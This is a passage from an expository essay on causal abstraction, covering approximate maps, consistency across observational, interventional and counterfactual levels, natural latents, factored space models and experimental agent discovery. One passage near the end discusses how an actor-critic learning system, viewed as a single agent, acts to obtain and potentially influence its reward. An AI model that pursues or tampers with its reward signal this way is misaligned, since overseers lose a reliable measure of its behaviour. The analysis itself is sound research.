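The expected error is 0.1. Lower settings of X̄ give proportionally smaller errors, so 0.1 is the largest expected error and therefore the error of the whole map. If only large errors matter, one could instead use the probability that the error exceeds some threshold. For a threshold of 0.4, that probability is 0.2.

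The intervention distribution describes how the agent acts, not how the Xs affect the Ys. An agent that always put everything into X2 would have an expected error of 0.5 with this map, but switching to Ȳ = 3X̄ would eliminate the error. Likewise, a fan makes average temperature a better variable without changing the laws of heat.

The total error depends on whether one simplifies before or after summarizing. If one first summarizes the detailed model exactly and then simplifies the summary, introducing an error of at most α, the total error is at most α. If one simplifies the detailed model first, summarizing it can magnify the error. In the election with 99 voters, getting one vote wrong is a small error in the detailed model, but it can change the winner. The ideal gas law is also derived by simplifying first, since one assumes that the particles collide without friction and then replaces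 their energies with a temperature.

A related theorem in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* shows that if each variable in an approximate map summarises its own group of territory variables, the map is an exact map of a hypothetical territory. That territory has the same variables as the real one but different equations. The theorem does not establish how much the two sets of equations differ.

### Agreement at each level

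Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, define faithfulness one question at a time. A map is consistent with the territory on a question if the probability it gives to an answer equals the total probability of the territory states that τ turns into that answer. It is consistent at a level (seeing, doing or imagining) if it is consistent on every question at that level that has a counterpart on the map. Some questions have no counterpart. For example, if a map replaces a dish's carbohydrate, fat and protein with its calories, then 5 grams of carbohydrate and 5 grams of protein both become 20 calories, so one can't use the map to ask about carbohydrate alone.

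Their example is a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half the patients are wealthy. Taking both doses helps wealthy patients, who are better nourished and cared for, but does nothing for the rest. Wealthy patients are also far more likely to take both doses. A researcher simplifies the model by dropping wealth and merging the doses into one variable, treatment, which is 1 if the patient took both doses and 0 otherwise.

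Xia and Bareinboim build two maps with these variables. In the naive map, treated patients recover with probability 0.853 and untreated patients with probability 0.1, and independent noise decides the two outcomes. The other map has the same two visible variables but keeps wealth as an unobserved background variable that affects both. The first two rows of the table use their figures, and the third follows from their equations.

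| Question | Territory | Naive map | Map with hidden wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who took both doses, how many recovered? | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| If everybody had to take both doses, how many would recover? | 50% | 85.3% | 50% |
| Of those who took both doses and recovered, how many would have recovered without treatment? | 0.7% | 10% | 0.7% |

The naive map is consistent on every observational question but gives wrong answers about interventions, because about 94% of the patients who chose to take both doses were wealthy, compared with only half of all patients. Both maps use the same state map τ, so a good choice of variables doesn't guarantee good equations between them.

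Xia and Bareinboim prove that a map agreeing with the territory at one level will almost never agree with it at a higher level unless something besides the data constrains the map. The result extends the theorem about Pearl's hierarchy from two models with the same variables to a map and its territory. Even with unlimited observations of the patients and a map that fitted them perfectly, we could not work out the 50% in the second row.

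An assumption about causes can close the gap. Xia and Bareinboim assume a causal diagram over the map's variables, which is easier to supply than one over the territory's variables because there are fewer of them and people usually understand them better. Few people could draw a diagram of how the pixels in an image affect one another, for example. For some questions, the diagram and the data together determine the answer, so every map that fits both gives the right one. For other questions, maps that fit both can still give different answers.

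If a map agrees with the territory at all three levels, the definition reduces to constructive abstraction. However, the map and territory may first have to be replaced by models that have different equations but give the same answers to every question at those levels.

### One name for interventions with different effects

For some choices of τ, such as total cholesterol, no equations would work. Total cholesterol violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. If two territory states have the same summary, the equations for each group of variables must turn them into results that also have the same summary, under every background condition. A map that is consistent at all three levels exists if and only if this condition holds for the territory or for some model that agrees with the territory at all three levels.

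A different summary of the same variables may meet the condition. In Xia and Bareinboim's simplified version of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL are each either 0 or 1, and the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and 0.1 otherwise. The difference LDL − HDL meets the condition, but the sum does not. The difference merges only two cases, the one where both variables are 0 and the one where both are 1, and the risk is 0.1 in each.

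People rarely know the territory's equations, so they can't check the condition. Summaries designed to save space will usually violate the condition, because they discard detail without regard to its effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* offers a way to use such maps and illustrates it with an insurance example. Two companies each sell an expensive plan, a good cheap plan and a poor cheap plan. Claims succeed 90% of the time under the expensive plan and the good cheap plan, and 10% of the time under the poor one. Half of each company's customers have the expensive plan. At the more reputable company, 40% have the good cheap plan and 10% have the poor one. At its rival, 10% have the good cheap plan and 40% have the poor one. The map records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive.

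A projected abstraction fixes this by moving the lost detail into the map's unobserved background. The map gets a hidden variable for which cheap plan a customer has. In the worked example, its probabilities are the proportions in which each company sells those plans. Among the reputable company's cheap plans, 80% are good, so a claim under a cheap plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the rival, the probability is 0.26. The company therefore makes a difference on the map even when we hold the plan fixed at "cheap", so the diagram gains an arrow from company to claim, although in the territory the company affects a claim only through the plan.

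Setting the plan to "cheap" on the map now corresponds to a probability distribution over interventions in the territory. The definition does not determine that distribution, so somebody has to choose one that fits the intended use. If customers chose between the cheap plans by tossing a coin, the probability of success would be 0.5 at either company, and the extra arrow would be unnecessary. The Ȳ example used an intervention distribution to average the errors, but here the distribution goes into the map's own predictions. Those predictions are then right on average, though each customer has either a 90% or a 10% chance of success, not 74%.

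### Counterfactuals when the map has no equations

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, objects to hidden variables like the one in the insurance map. He wants every variable in a causal model to stand for a real property of the world, and every combination of values to make sense. Some maps cannot meet these conditions and also be structural causal models, in which equations determine each variable's value from its causes and the background.

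In one of his examples, X is a number from 1 to 100, with all values equally likely, and Y and A both copy X. Suppose the territory contains no finer detail. The map replaces X with Z, which records only whether X is above 40. If it isn't, Y can be anything from 1 to 40, so Z alone doesn't determine Y. The standard fix is to add a hidden variable W so that Z and W together determine Y. When X is above 40, Y has 60 possible values, so W needs at least 60 values too. But when X is at most 40, the territory has only 40 possible states, so some combinations of Z and W can't correspond to distinct states. The hidden variable in the insurance map has the same defect. It could take the value "poor cheap plan" while the visible variable is "expensive", and the definition of a projected abstraction doesn't specify what should then happen to the claim.

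The map also leaves a correlation unexplained. Y and A are always equal, although neither affects the other. If X is at most 40, the probability that Y is 10 is 1/40, but it rises to 1 once we learn that A is 10. Ordinary causal models assume that a variable's direct causes account for such correlations (the Markov condition), and Z does not account for this one. Beckers grants that choosing a finer variable often restores the condition, but he sees no independent criterion for calling a variable such as Z a bad choice.

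The usual method for counterfactuals (infer the background conditions, intervene, solve the equations) doesn't work here because the high-level model has only probabilities. Beckers sketches an alternative. We reason back through τ from the high-level facts to the low-level states that could have produced them, choose a low-level intervention that carries out the high-level one, run the low-level model, and summarise the result. This also requires the probability of each low-level state given its summary, and of each low-level intervention given the high-level one.

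Suppose that Y is 10, so X must have been 10, and we ask what Y would have been if X had been above 40. The territory determines Y for each value of X, but we have to decide how likely each value from 41 to 100 is. If they are equally likely, Y has a 1/60 chance of being any one of them. This choice of probabilities matters even when the condition is already true. If X had been at most 40, as in fact it was, Y should still be 10. But if "at most 40" means drawing a new X from 1 to 40 with equal probability, Y will differ from 10 in 39 cases out of 40.

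Beckers does not develop this proposal, for three reasons. It needs a deterministic model of the territory, and he sees little evidence that one always exists. Many useful concepts, such as inflation or civil war, have no settled translation into low-level terms, so there is no τ to go back through. And "set X to some value at or below 40" is hard to define even within a single model. Pearl has concluded that any method for assigning precise probabilities to such either-or interventions must rest on ad hoc assumptions.

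The method Beckers does develop works directly with the map's probabilities. Once an outcome has occurred, the method sets its probability given the actual causes to 1 and leaves the probabilities of outcomes under other causes unchanged. In the drug trial from the opening section, half the patients recover with the drug and half without it. Suppose a treated patient recovers. Under one of the two models that fit the trial, this patient would certainly have stayed ill without the drug, and under the other, the patient would certainly have recovered anyway. Beckers's method gives a probability of 1/2 that the patient would have stayed ill, the same as for any untreated patient.

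He justifies this by arguing that if a model includes every cause, only chance remains, and a chance outcome in one situation is no evidence of what the outcome would have been in another. He cites a Russian roulette example by Gelman and Mikhaeil. Someone spins and fires a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and survives. If they had chosen a revolver with seven chambers, the probability of being shot would have been 1/7, and surviving the six-chamber revolver gives no reason to revise that figure.

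The argument is convincing for revolvers, but most maps leave out real causes. Both drug models contain a hidden U that determines who recovers, so the answer 1/2 is wrong under either. The naive map of the cancer drug makes the same mistake by treating recovery with and without the drug as independent, and gives 10% where the right answer is 0.7%. Beckers restricts his method to models that include every cause, and acknowledges that such models are hard to find in practice. His main examples of systems where we can know that a model is complete are human-made, such as computer programs.

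### Planning on a lossy map

An agent that only looks ahead doesn't need these counterfactuals. It needs to know how well the plan it picks will turn out, and an error bound helps with that. Suppose the map predicts the payoff of every available plan to within α, and the agent picks the plan with the highest prediction. The true payoff of that plan is at least the highest prediction minus α, and no plan's true payoff is more than the highest prediction plus α. The agent therefore does at most 2α worse than it would with the best plan. If the payoff is Ȳ and α is the expected error of 0.1, the agent loses at most 0.2 on average, though it can lose more on a single occasion.

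The guarantee needs an error bound for every plan on the map, not just an average over plans, because a map could be accurate about most plans but badly overestimate one, which the agent would then tend to choose. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* averages over the ways of carrying out an intervention but takes the worst case over interventions, and this is a good reason to do so. Averaging over the ways is safe only while the agent's habits stay the same and nobody else chooses how it carries out its plans. If an opponent chooses, the relevant error is 0.5.

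An agent can also learn the wrong map from good data. If it watches patients who chose their own treatment, it will expect 85% to recover, but if it then treats everyone, only 50% will. It could find this out by running a trial, because it would then see what happens when it assigns the treatment itself.

The 2α bound also covers only plans that the map can express. On the insurance map, an agent at the reputable company can choose an expensive plan with a 90% chance of a successful claim or a cheap one with a 74% chance. If a successful claim matters enough to the agent, it will buy the expensive plan. In the territory, the good cheap plan gives the same 90% chance for less money, but the agent can't consider it because the map doesn't distinguish between the two cheap plans. The agent would miss this best option even if every number on the map were right for a customer who asks simply for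 "a cheap plan". To find it, the agent would have to split "cheap" into two values, which would make the map slightly larger.

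## Abstraction as keeping the information that matters far away

The commuting condition tests a summary that somebody has already chosen. It rules out total cholesterol but gives no method for finding a better variable. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth starts instead from the system to be summarized. He proposes that an abstraction of a region keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer and waits for the answer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because they affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. An astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat every other star as a point with a mass and a position, because the arrangement of mass inside a star makes almost no difference at that distance.

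### What survives the noise

To apply the idea to a variable X, we first decide which other variables count as near it. A function f is then an adequate summary of X if

P(far variables | f(X)) = P(far variables | X).

We average over the nearby variables, so they do not appear in the formula. X itself always meets the condition, so the interesting summary is the smallest one that does.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains why most detail about a region is lost far away from it. Things interact directly only with their neighbours, so if we picture nested shells around the region, the inside affects the outside only through each shell in turn. The amount of information a shell carries about the region cannot increase from one shell to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. The only information left at long range is therefore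 information that each shell passes on almost perfectly to the next. Wentworth calls this the telephone theorem.

Suppose each shell copies two bits from the shell before it, the first perfectly and the second with a 10% chance of flipping. After ten steps the second bit is right 55% of the time, and after twenty steps 50.6% of the time. A distant observer who knows the first bit therefore has nearly all the information about the region that is still available.

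In a sealed container of gas, collisions correspond to the noisy copying. They scramble the positions and velocities of individual molecules but conserve the total energy. Measuring one patch of the gas therefore gives a good estimate of the temperature elsewhere, but almost no other information about distant patches.

The information that matters far away can depend on the direction. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagines a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Shells drawn along one beam would yield a different summary from shells drawn along the other. Wentworth accepts this. The *Simpsons* episode is an abstraction specific to one cone of air, just as a gear's rotation speed is specific to the gear.

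We can also use the gear to motivate a definition that does not mention distance. We can work out its rotation speed from any small patch of metal, then use it to predict the motion of many other patches. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* presents this kind of redundancy as equivalent to information at a distance.

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

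- Mediation: given the latent, the observed parts X1 to Xn are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

The die example uses a looser form of redundancy, in which we can still recover the latent after dropping any one part. With only two parts, the looser and stricter forms are the same.

Both conditions can hold approximately, with errors measured in bits (complete uncertainty about a fair coin is one bit). The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. For two parts, the mediation error is the information they still share once we know the latent. Temperature nearly satisfies both conditions, because every sizeable chunk of a gas gives almost the same reading, and the molecules in well-separated chunks are almost independent given that reading.

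An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from each part (redundancy) and accounts for everything the parts have in common (mediation). If two letters share a date and are otherwise unrelated, the date is an exact natural latent. A fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time have no exact natural latent, because only a constant can be determined with certainty from either one alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they usually agree. Using the original bit as the latent gives no mediation error but a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, while using a constant gives no redundancy error but a mediation error of 0.53 bits.

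Suppose a coin's bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the coin is flipped 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. If each flip is a separate part, strict redundancy fails because one flip reveals little about the bias, but the looser form nearly holds. If 600 flips land heads, dropping any one of them changes the estimated bias by less than 0.001, while the estimate is uncertain by about 0.015. On average, the missing flip would add about 0.0007 bits to what the other 999 reveal about the bias.

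Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping the observations into a few large parts. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch determines the first batch's median with an error of 0.058 bits. Most of this error comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

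The median is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them. If we know that a coin favours heads, we still don't know whether it lands heads 55% or 95% of the time. The bias has the opposite problem, since no finite number of flips determines it exactly. If we round it to one decimal place, the redundancy error is about 0.3 bits, but the batches still share about 1 bit given the rounded value. Finer rounding makes the bias harder to recover, and coarser rounding leaves more of the shared information unexplained. Longer batches don't bring both errors close to zero for any choice of rounding, because they also share more information. The bias of a coin is therefore only a rough natural latent by the strict definition.

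### Translating between two agents

Natural latents let us say when one agent's concepts will make sense in another agent's model. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the same two parts of the world, X1 and X2, and make the same predictions about them. They may use different latents to explain what they observe, but X1 and X2 are independent given either agent's latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

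To see why naturalness is enough, suppose Alice can compute her latent from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latent, so the two values she computes are too. But those values are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent is therefore constant given Bob's, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

For the other direction, Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. He can also use X2. For Alice's guarantee to cover both cases, her latent must be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

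The approximate version says how uncertain someone who knows Bob's latent can be about Alice's. The limit is Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. In the coin example, the bias is an exact mediator and the median has a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so the bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits. (The median does not have to mediate for this bound to hold.)

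The guarantee covers translation in only one direction. If Alice thinks about a gas in terms of its temperature and Bob also tracks individual molecules, Bob can work out Alice's latent from his own, but not the reverse. They can translate both ways only if both latents are natural.

Critics of Wentworth's earlier results pointed out that the results concern information and ignore how an agent represents it. The same objection applies here. Bob's latent might be an encrypted version of Alice's, with exactly the same information, but Bob might need an impossible amount of computation to extract it. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but an agent with limited computing power may be unable to find it.

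### When a good predictor is a bad lever

Besides this account of inference from observations, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives a condition for planning: all ways of setting X that share a summary must have the same effects on the far variables, even if the agent also intervenes on some of those variables. This is the rule that total cholesterol violated, applied to far variables. For example, a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can summarise the first part of the trip as "reach the highway by noon" only if every route that does so has the same consequences for the Los Angeles part, whichever streets the driver takes there.

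Natural latents need not meet this condition, because they are defined only in terms of probabilities. Suppose a gas consists of a thousand equal patches. An agent that finds one patch 10 degrees warmer than expected can infer that the whole gas is about 10 degrees warmer. If the agent instead heats that patch by 10 degrees, the gas settles only 0.01 degrees warmer. The patch's temperature is an excellent predictor because it normally reflects the energy of the whole gas, and heating one patch breaks that connection.

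In other cases, no equation for the summary would give the right answer. Suppose that, of the three coins from the opening section that always land alike, coin 1 falls freely and coins 2 and 3 copy it. The shared face is an exact natural latent. If coins 1 and 2 are nearby and coin 3 is far away, the face of coin 2 is a perfect summary for predicting coin 3. But an agent can make coin 2 show tails in two ways. Setting only coin 2 to tails leaves coin 3 landing heads half the time, whereas forcing coin 1 to tails makes coin 3 show tails as well. The face of coin 1 predicts coin 3 equally well and, unlike the face of coin 2, meets the planning condition. Choosing between the two summaries therefore requires causal knowledge that the natural latent does not contain.

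### One model for both levels

The commuting accounts keep the map and the territory in separate models connected by τ, partly because a single causal diagram usually can't represent both. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an average. Let Y be the mean of X1 to Xn, and let Z be Y plus independent noise. Then Z is independent of the Xs given Y. Z is also independent of Y given the Xs, because the Xs determine Y. Any causal diagram that implied both independences would also imply that Z is independent of Y and the Xs altogether, which is false. So no diagram over these variables represents exactly the independences that hold.

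Their alternative starts from a set of independent sources of randomness, called factors. Every variable is a function of the factors, and a variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

For two independent Xs, the histories are as follows.

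| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| X1 | factor 1 |
| X1 and X2 together | factors 1 and 2 |
| Y, their mean | factors 1 and 2 |
| Z, the mean plus noise | factors 1 and 2, and the noise |

X1 comes before Y, and Y comes before Z. The pair of Xs and their mean have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other. This makes sense for a map variable and the territory variables it summarises, since the mean is not a later event caused by the Xs.

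Learning something can enlarge a variable's history. If we learn that two independent coins landed alike, the face of each depends on both factors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, with histories adjusted in this way, two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are statistically independent given it in every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

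Some statistical independences are therefore coincidences. Let X1 and X2 be fair coins. X1 is independent of X1 xor X2, but their histories overlap, and if X2 landed heads 51% of the time they would no longer be independent. (Garrabrant and colleagues make X1 the unfair coin, which would leave this particular independence intact.)

If we assume that an observed independence is not a coincidence, we can sometimes use it to work out causal order. Suppose someone sends a bit that is 1 in 30% of cases, along a line that flips 10% of bits regardless of their value. If the sent and received bits are the only variables, a causal diagram fits the data equally well with the arrow in either direction. But a factored space also contains the variable "the two bits differ". This variable is independent of the sent bit, since 10% of sent 0s and 10% of sent 1s arrive wrong. It is not independent of the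 received bit, since 20.6% of received 1s are wrong but only 4.5% of received 0s are. The sent bit and the error must then have separate histories, and the history of the received bit combines them, so the sent bit comes before the received bit. This argument would not work if the line flipped 1s more often than 0s.

The order depends on the factorisation, and any distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, in which all variables that vary have the same history and none comes strictly before another. The theory also has no counterpart of do(X=x). An agent can learn from it that the Xs come before Z, but not what changing the mean would do to Z. So although factored spaces remove the need for separate models, they don't replace the commuting condition.

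### Do different observers find the same abstractions?

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes Wentworth's broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He holds that some summaries are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. Part of his evidence is that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort possible images into apples and everything else that a baby who considered them all equally likely could never find the right one. Babies must therefore already expect some kinds of concept more than others. This is good evidence that humans share such expectations, but they also share a brain design and a set of senses, so it is weaker evidence about other minds.

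The main objection is that a summary is useful only to someone who already cares about what it predicts. If the territory is deterministic, then for any property of tomorrow's state, however bizarre, there is a property of today's state that predicts it perfectly, namely being one of the states that lead to it. Every property has a perfect predictor in this sense, so nothing in the territory makes one more worth tracking than another.

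Defenders reply that the world still limits which abstractions are useful. Anyone can define the point with half of the American population on either side of it, but hardly anything else depends on where that point is, whereas pressure affects many things. Opponents answer that which "things" to count depends on the senses and goals of whoever is counting. They accept that most minds in our universe might converge on the same abstractions, but say this needs evidence about the universe and the minds in it.

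A more technical version of the objection is that redundancy depends on how we divide the territory into parts. Let two particles have positions X1 = S + N1 and X2 = S + N2, where S is a shared component and N1 and N2 are independent noise terms with the same normal distribution. The positions share information about S. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the signed distance between them. These two quantities are independent, so this description of the same particles contains no redundant information.

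Wentworth answers that the local structure of physics provides a preferred division into variables. He thinks it would make no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and he expects changes of description within a patch to make no difference. His critics doubt that locality is enough to determine the division. The centre of mass is an ordinary variable, yet it depends on matter in distant places, and many small changes of description in overlapping patches can add up to one that mixes distant places.

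We get a different answer in the two-particle example if we ask whether the independence is coincidental. If S, N1 and N2 are the factors, the centre of mass and the separation both depend on N1 and N2, so they are not structurally independent. They are statistically independent only because the two noise terms have exactly the same spread, and a slight difference would make them correlated. This is a reason to be suspicious of the second description, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts those factors.

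Critics also objected that the telephone theorem describes an infinite limit, while useful abstractions work at ordinary distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing next to the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The translation theorem covers finite systems, and its error bounds apply to actual batches of flips, but it does not show that natural latents are small or that the systems people care about have them. Wentworth has also conceded that he assumed too quickly that conserved information would be small in practice. And redundancy does not obviously account for every useful concept. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, someone who sees only the sweater cannot tell that there are three things.

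The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what the parts are and what to expect from them, so it does not imply that minds must converge. Given that agreement, whether a latent is natural is a matter of fact. But if Bob's instruments respond to different features of the world, he will have different parts and may have different natural latents. Wentworth regards the boundary between an agent and its environment as one more abstraction, so in his view an embedded agent faces this choice of parts even when describing itself.

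## When a physical system may be modelled as an agent

A diagram of neurons or logic gates gives each part's value from its direct causes, and none of its variables is a goal or a plan. People routinely use high-level models in which an agent chooses an action for its expected effects. Such a model is faithful only if its predictions hold in the underlying system, where there are only ordinary causes. Some researchers think experiments can establish when this condition is met, while others think that treating a system as an agent is always optional.

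### Actions that depend on a model

Wentworth writes the form of an agent as (A → B) → A, where A is an action, B is its result, and A → B is a model that gives the result of each possible action. The agent takes such a model as input and returns an action, just as a chess player works out where each move would lead and then picks one.

In his example, an investor can put in any amount A from 0 to 1 and receives a payout B. If the payout is 2A, her net gain is 2A − A = A, so she invests 1. If somebody fixes the payout at 1.5, whatever she puts in, her net gain becomes 1.5 − A, so she invests 0. In an alternative model, A is an ordinary cause with the value 1, and no change to the payout can affect it.

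| | A chosen by the investor | A a plain cause equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | A = 1, B = 2 | A = 1, B = 2 |
| do(A=0.3) | B = 0.6 | B = 0.6 |
| do(B=1.5) | A = 0, B = 1.5 | A = 1, B = 1.5 |

The models differ only in the last row, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the investor or by making her invest a different amount.

In the last row, do(B=1.5) affects the investor's action because it replaces the equation for B, which she uses to choose. She acts before the payout arrives, so her action depends on how B responds to A, not on B's value. The model therefore contains no causal loop, and the row does not break the rule that an intervention affects only variables downstream of the one it sets.

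A reader asked Wentworth why he did not distinguish the actual model from the agent's beliefs about it. He replied that the two coincide for game theory's idealised players. In a low-level description they are always separate, and he counts any mismatch between them as a failure of the agent abstraction. For example, if somebody fixes the payout at 1.5 without telling the investor, she still invests 1, and the agent model gives the wrong answer.

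### Building an investor from plain causes

This leads to the problem of how parts that are not agents can make up an agent, which Wentworth calls the reductive agency problem. Adding arrows to an ordinary causal diagram only makes a larger ordinary diagram. He suggests that an ordinary diagram can still abstract into an agent diagram, provided that some interventions on its variables correspond to changes of rule on the map. He offers one partial case, a detector that reacts when somebody overrides a measurement. He does not have a general theory of which agentless models abstract into which agent models, and for which queries.

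The investor is simple enough to build. Let the territory have four ordinary variables:

- Terms is the text of a contract, either "double" or "fixed at 1.5".
- Memory copies Terms.
- A is 1 if Memory is "double" and 0 if it is "fixed".
- B is 2A if Terms is "double" and 1.5 if it is "fixed".

Nothing here weighs consequences. The map has only A and B, with A chosen to maximise B − A. If we translate "set Terms to fixed" as do(B=1.5), then A is 0 and B is 1.5 in both the territory and the map. Setting only Memory to "fixed" can also be translated, as do(A=0), because the misinformed investor puts in nothing and gets nothing back.

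But if the bank ignores the contract and pays 1.5, A stays at 1 in the territory. We can't translate this intervention as do(B=1.5), although it sets the same variable to the same value. The agent map is faithful only for rule changes that reach the investor's memory.

The map also covers contracts that this territory doesn't. Suppose a contract pays 1.5 to anyone who invests at least 0.4 and nothing to anyone else. On the map, the investor invests 0.4 and gains 1.1. To include this contract, the territory would need a new value for Terms, a new value for Memory and a new line in the equation for A. A territory with enough such lines could match the map on any finite list of contracts, so the size of the list matters when we judge whether the agent map is faithful.

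Grouping parts into larger units is not enough to make an agent in Wentworth's sense. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) group the 72 logic gates of a simulated block-catching creature into seven larger units, but their high-level model is still an ordinary causal model. They identify an agent by measuring how strongly the system constrains itself as a whole.

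### Discovering agents by experiment

The last row of the investment table illustrates the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

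The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese.

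| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A mouse that knows about these changes will adjust its choice. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which stands for that variable's equation or rule. The ordinary variables are the mouse's decision D, its position X and the reward U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. The mechanism variable for D is the mouse's decision rule, for X it is p, and for U it is q. Ordinary arrows run from D to X and from X to U. Arrows between the mechanism variables run the other way, from p and q to the decision rule, because the mouse considers the consequences when it chooses.

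An experimenter can intervene on a mechanism variable by changing the ice on every trial and waiting until the mouse has learned. To intervene on X itself, the experimenter moves the mouse in a single trial after it has finished learning, so it cannot adapt. In the investor's case, the corresponding interventions are rewriting the contract and having the bank ignore it.

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two with a further test. An arrow from the rule of a variable W to the rule of a variable V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

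1. V's rule still responds to W's rule after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it affects.
2. V's rule stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it affects.

The arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule meets both conditions. The reward affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut for condition 1. Condition 2 holds because the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The arrow from the ice rule fails condition 1. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is, the mouse's position makes no difference to the reward, and the mouse stops responding to the ice. The procedure therefore labels D as a decision and U as a utility, the thing the decision is for, and gives X neither label.

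In the full procedure, the experimenter first finds the arrows. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter intervenes to hold every other variable fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. The experimenter then finds the terminal arrows, labels the variables at their ends as decisions or utilities, and assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

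Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and its decisions and utilities form a connected group separate from those of other agents.
- Agents choose optimally after every change of rule.
- An agent facing a tie always breaks it in the same way.
- Only decision rules have terminal arrows pointing into them.
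- The experimenter can replace any variable's rule with any deterministic function of its direct causes.

These are strong assumptions, and several of them are about agents. The theorem shows that experiments can find the agents in a system made up of perfectly rational agents, but not that everything the procedure labels a decision in an unknown system is one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may produce false positives without the full assumptions. It also merges a human and a robot into one agent if they share a single utility, which violates the first assumption.

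### One agent or two

The number of agents can also depend on the level of description. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the actor-critic design for learning systems. A critic estimates the reward of each action, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's utility is high when its estimate matches the reward that follows.

Suppose action 1 earns 5 and action 2 earns 3, so the critic's estimates are 5 and 3 and the actor picks action 1. If we swap the rewards but hold the critic's estimates at 5 and 3, the actor keeps picking action 1, because it only follows the estimates. If the critic can relearn, its estimates become 3 and 5, and the actor switches to action 2. The critic and actor therefore respond to different rules, and the procedure finds two agents with different utilities.

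The distinction matters in practice. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had pointed out that one could reasonably draw a diagram in which only the critic is an agent. From that diagram, an incentive analyst would conclude that the system does not try to influence the reward, because the critic's only objective is to predict it. But the actor and critic together do pursue reward. If we keep only the action, the state of the world and the reward, we get a single agent that acts to obtain reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept this coarser diagram as accurate too.

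Dropping variables can also change the apparent goal. If we leave the cheese out of the diagram, the mouse's position has no further effects, and the procedure labels position as the utility. The mouse then appears to want to be in the right-hand square for its own sake. This diagram still gives correct predictions when the ice changes, but not when somebody moves the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more serious objection that the procedure requires knowing which variables are mechanism variables, but the definition does not specify what makes something a mechanism variable. We can write the same causal model with or without these labels, and the procedure finds an agent only in the labelled version.

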